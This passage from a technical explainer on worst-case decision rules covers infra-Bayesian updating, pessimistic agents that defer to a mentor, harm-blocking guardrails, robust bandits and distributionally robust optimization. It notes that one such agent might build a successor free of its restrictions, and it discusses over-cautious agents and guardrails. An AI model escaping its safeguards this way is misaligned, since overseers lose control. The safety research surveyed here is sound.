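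The final step puts the pairs back on a standard scale. With payoffs measured from 0 to 1, let E(0) be the score of an action that pays 0 in every remaining outcome, and E(1) the score of one that pays 1 in all of them. The rule subtracts E(0) from every offset, then divides all weights and offsets by E(1) − E(0). In the urn example, E(0) is 1/6 and E(1) is 1. The urn with 45 black balls gets weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and no offset, just as under Bayes' rule. The urn with 15 gets weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and an offset of 0.4. Red now scores 0.4 and black 0.6. This step rescales every action's score in the same way, so the ranking doesn't change. With a single distribution, the offset disappears and the result is Bayes' rule.

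The scores of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to the 4 and 6 that came from keeping only the best-fitting urn. Pires explains the connection through a family of rules that Gilboa and Schmeidler considered. Each rule compares actions after the news by assuming a fixed outcome in case the news had been different. If that outcome is the best possible prize, the rule amounts to keeping only the hypotheses that made the news most probable. In the urn example, yellow pays the best prize. The infra-Bayesian rule uses what the plan would actually have paid in that case, and stores it in a form that lets an agent keep updating without returning to the whole tree of possible histories.

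The rule also handles dilation. Suppose the person plans to bet on heads whatever the friend says, and the friend says "match". Keeping the bet scores 5q from this message plus an offset of 5(1 − q) from the other, which totals 5 for every q. Taking the certain 4 scores 2 + 5(1 − q), which is 2 in the worst case, so the person keeps the bet.

However, the rule is consistent with whatever plan the person had, even a bad one. If they had planned to take the 4 after "no match", the offset would be 2 for every q. Betting on heads after "match" would then score 5q + 2, which is 2 at worst, while taking the 4 would score 4. They would therefore take the 4 after either message, even though betting on heads after both is worth 5. So an agent that uses this update still has to find the best whole plan at the start.

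Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost objection is more basic. It applies here because the choice now depends on prizes that the person can no longer win. If a yellow ball had paid c instead of 10, red would score 3.33 + c/6 and black 1.67 + c/2, so the person bets on black if c is above 5 and on red if it is below. The updated pairs therefore mix belief with value. A Bayesian can update first and choose goals later, whereas an infra-Bayesian who changes goals has to start again from the original set. These drawbacks seem acceptable to someone who chose the plan for its guarantee, since abandoning it halfway gives up that guarantee, but they are harder to accept for someone who never made a plan.

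An update may also keep a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted. Suppose that yellow pays nothing and the set also includes an urn with 90 yellow balls. Conditioning drops this urn as soon as the person hears "not yellow". The infra-Bayesian rule keeps it as a pair with no weights and an offset of 0, so red and black both score 0 and tie, as they did before the news. The final step then fails because E(1) − E(0) is 0.

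Prior weights solve this problem. The person can give the all-yellow urn a weight of 0.1 and the original set of urns a weight of 0.9, and take the worst case only within the original set. Red then scores 0.9 × 3.33 = 3 and black scores 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.5. The refuted urn adds 0 to both, so it no longer affects the choice. Updating multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by that hypothesis's value of E(1) − E(0). For a single distribution, this value is the probability it assigned to the news. The all-yellow urn's weight therefore falls to 0, as it would for a Bayesian.

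## Can an agent learn while it plans for the worst case?

An agent that assumes the worst about every untried action may never try one. Suppose that Safe always yields 2 and reveals nothing, while a single trial of Bold would show which of H1, H2 and H3 is true. Over N rounds, Safe guarantees 2N. Trying Bold once and then playing the best action for the true hypothesis guarantees only 2N − 22, because under H3 the trial yields −20 and the best action yields 2 in each of the remaining N − 1 rounds. An agent following the worst-case rule therefore plays Safe, even if there are a million rounds to come and it could have received 8 more in each under H1.

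A Bayesian agent does better if it plans far enough ahead. If H3 has a weight of 0.8 and H1 is twice as likely as H2, the trial loses 22 with probability 0.8 and otherwise gains 8 or 4 in every round. On average, the trial is worth making if there are at least 14 rounds, whereas under the worst-case rule it is not worth making for any number of rounds.

An agent cannot safely learn by trying everything when mistakes can be permanent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent can be sure of learning the best policy in every environment only if it eventually tries every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. One line of research therefore has a mentor do the exploring. In another, infra-Bayesianism, the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis and can learn which hypotheses are true.

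### Leaving exploration to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can ask a mentor to choose its next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has prior weights on a countable set of world models and updates them by Bayes' rule. In these models, the next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with less weight on later ones, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

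To plan, the agent applies the trimming rule described earlier to its posterior weights. It keeps its most probable models, which together hold more than a fraction β of the weight, and plans for the worst case among them. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

At each step, the agent decides whether to defer as follows:

- It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and computes X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
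- It computes Y, the value of its own plan under the worst of its top models.
- It draws a random positive number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
- It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.3, the agent defers when Z is below 0.5, which happens with probability 1/4. If X is only 0.35, the probability of deferring falls to 1/40. The agent therefore defers mostly when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious plan.

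Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least about as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. Roughly, a model can keep its weight only if it eventually predicts the results of the agent's behaviour as well as the true model does. As long as the mentor's policy looks much better, the agent keeps deferring and seeing the results of the mentor's actions. Its top models' predictions about those actions come to agree, so its worst-case estimate of them gets close to the truth and the agent starts taking those actions itself.

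The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, "heads" gives a reward of 1, "tails" gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. But the theorem guarantees only the mentor's level of performance and doesn't bound how long the agent takes to reach it. If the mentor always plays Safe, the agent may never learn that Bold gives a higher reward.

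### How a model of disaster deters the agent

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example the first time anyone switches off a certain alarm. Let μ be the true model, and let μ_E be a model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ). If μ_E is among the agent's top models, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then avoids causing E itself, either by choosing a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there isn't one, by deferring to the mentor.

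The model μ_E is certain to be among the top models if its weight exceeds 1 − β, because the other models then don't have enough weight between them to reach β. The remaining danger is an unlucky run of observations that lowers the weight of μ, and with it the weight of μ_E. Cohen and Hutter show that the true model's weight has a probability of at most 1/k of ever falling to 1/k of its initial value. The protection can fail only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/c_E. Setting k = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β) therefore gives

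probability that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

Suppose c_E is 0.001 and w(μ) is 0.1, so their product is 0.0001. To keep the probability of failure to 1%, 1 − β has to be 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001. The agent must then plan for the worst case among models that cover 99.9999% of its belief. With β = 0.99, the bound is 1 − 100 = −99, which guarantees nothing.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that a period of mentor-led actions at the start could raise the weight of the true model, but in this example that helps by a factor of ten at most. The size of c_E is a harder problem. If a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its description, c_E = 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes about 10 bits to describe. For an event that takes 30 bits, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻¹². The main attraction of the theorem is that the designers don't have to describe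 E, but they still have to choose β without knowing c_E for the events that worry them.

The results also assume that the true world is among the agent's world models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. For the safety result, the world models must also include μ_E for every event of concern. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within given limits on time and memory, so the theorem covers only events that a program can detect within similar limits. Computing the posterior over such a set is intractable, and they say the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models.

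The theorem protects only against first occurrences. If the mentor has caused E once, even by accident, the theorem doesn't protect against the agent causing it again. It also applies to good events as strongly as to bad ones, since there is a μ_E for curing a disease as well as for starting an epidemic.

### Similar caution from an average

Ebtekar and Cohen build a similar agent that maximises the ordinary Bayesian average instead of taking a minimum. Its models allow rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards are always between 0 and 1. When the best available average is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.

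Suppose the mixture gives probability p to a reward of −L forever after some new event. The average reward is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to bring in the mentor. Pascal's mugging relies on the same effect, but here the designers included the huge payoff on purpose.

The agent also follows a mentor at random times, which become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it does about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, so they have a rate of learning where Cohen and Hutter had none. They also limit how often a low average brings in a mentor. The expected number of such steps over the agent's whole life is at most

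L ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. With L = 1,999, w(μ) = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 460,000 steps, or more than five days for an agent that acts once a second.

If L is large enough, this agent never causes E before a mentor does, but each extra bit in the shortest description of E doubles the required L. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly and that it avoids novelty even when it is harmless. They also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

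Other researchers have proved different guarantees for agents with mentors. Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but the agent needs a Bayesian posterior that is usually intractable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a no-regret guarantee (average regret per step tends to 0) for problems in which some mistakes are irreversible, and it assumes no prior knowledge of the environment.

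### Bounding the harm from one action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the worst case over plausible hypotheses to the narrower task of deciding whether to block an action that an AI system proposes. They aim to block the action if its probability of harm under the true hypothesis is above some limit. An average over hypotheses can miss the danger if most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict no harm, so they use the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis.

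One method for deciding which hypotheses are plausible ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is in the set at every step. When it is in the set, the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set is at least the true probability of harm. For a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires α to be below 0.005.

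Suppose that Bold causes harm with probability 0 under H1, 0.01 under H2 and 0.5 under H3. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.053, so a guardrail that applies a 10% limit to the average allows Bold. Suppose the guardrail applies that limit to the worst-case bound instead. With α = 0.1, all three hypotheses stay in the set and the bound is 0.5, so the guardrail blocks Bold. With α = 0.2, H3 drops out and the bound falls to 0.01, so the guardrail allows Bold.

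Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent draws from one distribution. After enough data, the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and probability of harm never gives a probability of harm below the true one. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

They tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes and ends the game if a reward is too high. Each of 10,000 games lasted up to 25 pulls. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. Values in between did slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the plain average, which also prevented every explosion when the limit was low enough. A strict limit on the average therefore worked as well as a worst case over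 hypotheses in this test, but the agent's prior was correct, which favours averaging.

Over-caution remains an open problem for this method, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail that returns to averaging over hypotheses instead of taking the worst case. A system trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But they measure danger by the posterior rather than by the true world, so the proof doesn't cover hazards to which the posterior assigns too low a probability.

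### The worst case inside each hypothesis

In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, a hypothesis can give each policy a whole credal set of possible distributions. The agent has ordinary weights over these hypotheses and takes the worst case only inside each one:

score of π = Σ_h w_h · min_{P in h(π)} E_P(reward)

If every credal set contains one distribution, this is the Bayesian mixture. If there is a single hypothesis that contains everything, it is the worst-case rule. Between these extremes, the agent can learn which hypotheses hold, while it stays cautious about whatever they leave open. (The update rule described earlier changes the weights as evidence comes in.)

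*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant number of leisure trips on average. How the trips divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and nobody can predict it. Each hypothesis fixes the average total and leaves the division open. The city can learn the total from experience and then set the lights for the worst division. The city's hypothesis can be true although it is incomplete, like Ingrid's description of Omega's questions.

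This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option, or "arm", and sees only the outcome of that arm. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis h gives every arm x a credal set h(x), and a round goes as follows:

- The learner picks an arm x.
- An adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for x.
- The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and earns r(x, y).

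An arm's guarantee under h is its lowest expected reward over h(x). Let V* be the highest guarantee of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is

R_T = T · V* − expected total reward

This benchmark is lower than the usual one. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees 0.6 from arm A and 0.5 from arm B, but B actually averages 0.9. A learner who always picks A has no regret, although B would have earned much more. Kosoy accepts the lower benchmark because conditions may change from round to round in ways that no hypothesis describes, so B's past results are no guarantee of its reward in the next round.

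The benchmark rises when the hypotheses are more specific. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains a true hypothesis that guarantees 0.8 from B, a learner with low regret under every true hypothesis must earn nearly 0.8 per round.

Kosoy proved that an agent can limit the growth of its regret to about √T, where T is the number of rounds, in a class of robust bandits. This class includes ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features. With 100 times as many rounds, regret grows about tenfold, so regret per round falls to about a tenth. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for problems with many unknown parameters and extended the theory to many more kinds of problems. For reinforcement learning in which the agent plays many separate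 episodes, they reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. They did not address whether a computer could run their algorithms in a reasonable time.

### Optimism about what the adversary can do

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) take up that question in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Their learner keeps a set of the average outcomes it expects the adversary can produce, and scores each arm by its worst case over that set. The set starts small and grows only when an arm's outcomes fall clearly outside it. When the set is too small, these scores are too high, so the learner overrates arms it knows little about and tries them. If an arm does clearly worse than expected, the set grows to include the bad outcomes and the arm's score falls. The learner thus assumes a favorable hypothesis but plans for the worst the adversary could do under it. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast,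 takes seriously the possibility that anything new will bring zero reward forever.

Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm plays each chosen arm for a fixed number of rounds before choosing again, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to √T with an algorithm that stops playing an arm as soon as the evidence against the current estimate is strong enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same limit.

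The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations that meet a technical condition. With a small change, the problem becomes NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes instead form a simplex (the set of all distributions over a finite list) or the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve many famous problems for which no fast algorithm is known. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. Good regret bounds therefore don't yet provide an agent that could handle large problems.

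These results are consistent with the need for a mentor, because a bandit has no traps. A learner that chooses badly loses at most one round's reward and has the same arms available in the next round. Cohen and Hutter note that no regret bound is possible in fully general environments, where one action can ruin everything that follows. Even in a bandit, optimism can lead to large losses if a single round can go very badly, since Kosoy and Pathak's bound grows with the range of possible rewards.

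### An experiment with a trapped arm

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit of this dangerous kind. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world, that is all it has to learn. In a "risky" world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of that loss on each pull of the risky arm. That arm then averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3.

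The Bayesian agents had an exact prior probability that the world was risky. Greedy agents always picked the arm with the highest average reward, while Thompson sampling agents drew a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acted on it. The infra-Bayesian agent gave equal weight to each possibility for which arm was which, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. In the table, regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

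| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior on "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
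| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson Bayesian | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesian with the right prior both had a median regret of 9.6, the regret from one pull of the trapped arm. The greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior kept pulling that arm and had a median regret of 609.6, equal to about 64 pulls.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, which equals 99 pulls of the worse arm at a regret of 0.4 each. The agent does learn which arm gives a reward more often, but then avoids that arm because it would be the trapped one in a risky world. The other arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it never shows whether the danger is real.

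The choice of priors explains most of the difference between the agents. If a is the probability that the world is risky, the arm that pays more often has an average value of 0.7 − 10a, and the other has 0.3. These are equal at a = 0.04, so a greedy Bayesian who gives risky worlds any probability above 4% prefers the arm that pays less often, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Someone with no idea which kind of world they are in might well start at 50%, and would be cautious too. The very large regrets come from giving risky worlds a prior of 1% when 99% of worlds are risky. The experiment shows that a confident and badly wrong prior is dangerous and that the worst-case rule protects against it, but not that the rule beats a Bayesian with a moderate prior. Aryal and colleagues also didn't report how a Bayesian who gives risky worlds a 99% prior does when most worlds are safe, where it would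 presumably be about as overcautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the chance of a reward can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of chances, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2.

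The infra-Bayesian agent continues to pick arm 2 even if arm 1 has the higher chance of reward in every round. That is sensible if an adversary sets the chances, since the adversary could lower arm 1's chance as soon as the agent switched. If arm 1's chance is always 0.7 and arm 2's is always 0.4, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per round and never finds out. By the robust-bandit definition, its regret is still zero, because 0.4 is the best guarantee under its only hypothesis. To do better, it would need a second, more specific hypothesis, for example that arm 1's chance is always at least 0.6. If that hypothesis were true, a learner with low regret would have to discover this and earn nearly 0.6 per round.

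## What has distributionally robust optimization shown?

Much of the experimental evidence on the worst-case rule comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a method for making decisions from data. Instead of a short list of hypotheses, DRO takes the worst case over an ambiguity set, which often contains every distribution close to the data. The problem is to find the decision x that solves

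min_x max_{Q in A} E_Q[loss(x, ξ)]

where ξ is the uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's demand, A is the ambiguity set, and E_Q is the expected value under the distribution Q. This is the worst-case rule with losses in place of values. As Chen and colleagues point out, the inner maximum is also the upper expectation of the loss when A is a credal set.

### What goes into the ambiguity set

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses three standard kinds of set, and machine-learning researchers often use a fourth, the group set.

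- A moment set contains every distribution with certain features, such as a given mean and variance.
- A divergence ball contains every distribution whose divergence from a reference distribution is at most some radius. The reference is usually the data itself, with equal weight on each observation. One common divergence is Kullback–Leibler, another name for relative entropy.
- A Wasserstein ball also has a radius, but it measures how far probability has to move. Moving 10% of the probability by 5 units gives a distance of 0.5.
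- A group set contains every mixture of several known groups, such as patients from different hospitals.

These sets differ in which unforeseen outcomes they allow. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that a Kullback–Leibler ball excludes any outcome that has zero probability under the reference distribution. If the reference is past data, such a ball can only reweight outcomes already observed. A Wasserstein ball can also include new outcomes.

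### How much should a shop order?

In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Suppose each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. Demand was 10 on 30% of past days, 20 on 50% and 30 on 20%. An order of 20 costs 30 when demand is 10 and 80 when demand is 30, so its average cost is 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 25, the lowest of any order.

Suppose demand could be anything from 0 to 110, and a share ε of future days may be unrelated to past days. Chen and colleagues prove that the set of distributions this allows, called a contamination set, is a ball of radius ε under a suitable divergence. As with the contaminated priors described earlier, the worst-case cost over this set is (1 − ε) times the average cost plus ε times the highest cost.

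| Order | Average cost on past demand | Highest cost | Worst-case cost, radius 0.1 | Worst-case cost, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 720 | 94.5 | 233.5 |
| 30 | 33 | 640 | 93.7 | 215.1 |
| 80 | 183 | 240 | 188.7 | 200.1 |

The best order changes from 20 to 30 at a radius of about 0.09, and from 30 to 80 at about 0.27, so the shop should order 30 at radius 0.1 and 80 at radius 0.3. If demand continues as before, ordering 30 instead of 20 costs an extra 8 a day, a modest premium for protection, while ordering 80 costs an extra 158. Ordering 80 would be sensible if the shop expected demand of 110 on more than 27% of days, but few shops with this record would.

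The other sets lead to quite different orders. With a Wasserstein ball and no upper limit on demand, the shop orders 20 at every radius. Moving demand by one unit raises the cost by at most 8, and an adversary can get arbitrarily close to that rate by moving a tiny probability to very high demand. A radius of 1 therefore adds 8 to the worst-case cost of every order, and a radius of 5 adds 40, so the ranking of the orders doesn't change. The worst-case cost of ordering 20 rises from 25 to 33 at a radius of 1 and to 65 at a radius of 5.

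A Kullback–Leibler ball around the past data contains only reweightings of the demands 10, 20 and 30. Once its radius exceeds ln 5, or about 1.61, it contains every possible weighting, and the best order stays at 24.5 for any larger radius. Similarly, in experiments by Chen and colleagues, one method based on this divergence gave the same results at radius 5 as at radius 10.

If the shop knows only that demand has a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 7, as in the past data, a formula Herbert Scarf published in 1958 gives an order of 22.6. The average cost of that order is at most 34.3 under any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. So a shop can call an order of either 20 or 80 "robust", and the choice of the set of distributions matters at least as much as its radius.

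### What the radius promises

A Wasserstein ball of radius 0 around the data contains only the data, so distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the average past loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that when the radius spans the whole range of outcomes, DRO becomes classical robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome.

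Between these extremes, a statistician can choose a radius large enough that the ball contains the true distribution with, for example, 95% probability. If the ball does contain it, the true expected loss of every decision is at most that decision's worst-case score. This includes the decision the optimiser picks, which matters because a search for the lowest estimated loss tends to find a decision whose estimate is too low. *Decomposition Algorithm for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric* (2017) credits Esfahani and Kuhn with a guarantee of this kind for Wasserstein balls.

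The 95% guarantee holds across random samples, so about one sample in twenty may give a ball that doesn't contain the true distribution. The guarantee also assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the sample. It gives only an upper limit on the expected loss, and the actual expected loss may be far lower.

A wrong model requires a larger radius. In Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, the centre of the ball comes from a fitted model, and the sufficient radius has two parts:

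radius ≥ sampling error + distance from the truth to the nearest distribution in the model

The radius has to be the sum of the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, and the distance from the truth to the nearest distribution in the model, which doesn't shrink. Suppose the sampling error is 0.2 with 100 observations and the distance is 0.3. The radius then has to be 0.5. With 10,000 observations, the sampling error falls to 0.02, but the radius still has to be 0.32.

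The larger ball also includes unrealistic distributions. Dellaporta and colleagues illustrate this with a bell-shaped model fitted to data in which 20% of the observations are outliers. The outliers pull the fitted model towards them, so its divergence from the true distribution is 0.38, while its divergence from an unrealistic distribution with a much higher mean is only 0.18. Any ball around the fitted model that is large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains the unrealistic one, and the decision maker has to plan for it.

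In practice, researchers often choose the radius by testing several values on held-out data. Chen and colleagues do this because they can't tell from the training data how contaminated future data will be. This is reasonable, but a radius chosen this way no longer comes with the 95% guarantee.

### The price of robustness

Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky (2025), in *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets*, trace over-conservative solutions in classical robust optimization to the shape of the uncertainty set and the use of the worst case as the objective. One remedy for a poorly shaped set is to build it from several smaller pieces that follow the data closely, leaving out the empty space between them.

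Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a different remedy in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Their planner assumes that at most Γ of the uncertain quantities will take their worst values at once. The price of robustness is what the planner gives up for this protection.

Suppose a lorry can carry 1,100 kg, and each package weighs 10 kg on average but may independently be up to 1 kg heavier or lighter. If every package weighed exactly 10 kg, the lorry could take 110. If the planner allows for every package being 1 kg overweight, it can take only 100. If the planner allows for 30 packages being 1 kg overweight, it can take 107, only three fewer than with no uncertainty, because 107 × 10 + 30 = 1,100. The chance of overloading it is then at most e^(−Γ²/2n) = e^(−900/214), or about 1.5%, where Γ = 30 is the number of overweight packages allowed for and n = 107 is the number loaded.

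The saving depends on the errors being independent, since 107 separate errors rarely all go the same way. If the same faulty scale weighed every package, they could all be overweight, and only the limit of 100 would be safe. A mistake shared by all the hypotheses causes the same problem.

### Protecting the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the worst-case rule to groups within a dataset. In one task, a neural network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, so a network could do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land.

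Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the images. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

min_θ max_g (average loss of network θ on group g)

The groups take the place of hypotheses. Adding mixtures of the groups doesn't change the worst-case score, so the rule also covers every mix of them.

The table shows each network's accuracy on new data for the group where it did worst. The second task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The third was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

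| Task | Training method | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

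With standard training, Group DRO helped on birds but hardly at all on the other two tasks. The networks were large enough to classify almost every training example correctly, so the loss was near zero in every group, and minimizing the average loss gave almost the same solutions as minimizing the worst group's loss. The gap in accuracy between groups appeared only on new data. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping the training early, prevents a perfect fit. The network then gets some training examples wrong, and Group DRO keeps these errors from being concentrated in the rare group, as they are under ordinary training.

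On birds, Group DRO with a strong penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% under standard training to 84.6%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.6%. But optimising for the worst case over the training data was not enough by itself, since a network can do well on it by memorising the data.

Group DRO has the same problem that arose when H1 carried an unavoidable tax. Suppose the labels in one group are as random as coin flips. The usual training loss for that group can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, so reducing any other group's loss below that level doesn't improve the group DRO objective.

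### Why balls around the data help less

Unlike a set of groups, a divergence ball can be chosen without knowing what might go wrong. But in 2018 Weihua Hu and colleagues proved that, for classification errors, using one usually leads to the same classifier as ordinary training. If an adversary can double the weight of any example, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of the data has a worst-case error of 10%, and one that is wrong on 8% has a worst-case error of 16%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, until the worst-case errors reach 100%. Training uses smoother losses than the error rate, so the two methods can differ in practice, but the result is a reason to expect little benefit from the ball.

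Recent experiments are consistent with this. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) compared many methods on five tasks that use tables of data, such as predicting whether a customer will default on a loan. It grouped the examples by their correct answer and a personal or other attribute.

| Method | Uses true groups? | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy over groups |
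|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | No | 44.7% | 72.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | No | 43.2% | 69.0% |
| Tail average (CVaR) | No | 45.6% | 69.1% |
| χ² divergence ball | No | 47.8% | 70.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.8% | 76.5% |
| Pretrained model with balanced examples | Yes | 72.0% | 80.1% |
| Pretrained model with DRO over estimated groups | No | 72.6% | 79.3% |

The methods that reweight individual examples gained at most about 3 percentage points over ordinary training, while Group DRO gained 27. Part of the success of the last two methods may come from their pretrained models, but the model in the last row reached only 47.9% before its DRO training. When Kim and colleagues trained that model with a χ² ball instead of groups, it did worse on the worst group at every radius they tried than it did with the plain average.

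The method with balanced examples trains the model on equal numbers of examples from each group, without taking a worst case, and it did about as well as Group DRO. A possible reason is that, by the minimax theorem, a worst-case policy is also optimal for some weighting of the hypotheses, and equal weights may be close to that weighting. But balancing did slightly worse on income data from three US states, where Group DRO reached 78.0% on the worst group, balanced examples 76.1% and an ordinary network 63.7%. Much of the benefit of Group DRO may therefore come from knowing the groups and giving the small ones more weight, with the worst case serving as a convenient way to find the weights.

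In two other comparisons, Group DRO again had higher worst-group accuracy than DRO over a ball of distributions. In an income-prediction task in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with standard DRO and 56% with Group DRO. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on online comments and measured accuracy on 16 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 2% with ordinary training, 23% with the tail average, 25% with a χ² ball and 46% with Group DRO. Mean accuracy fell from 89% with ordinary training to 77% with Group DRO, a much larger drop than in Sagawa and colleagues' networks.

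### When the groups are wrong or incomplete

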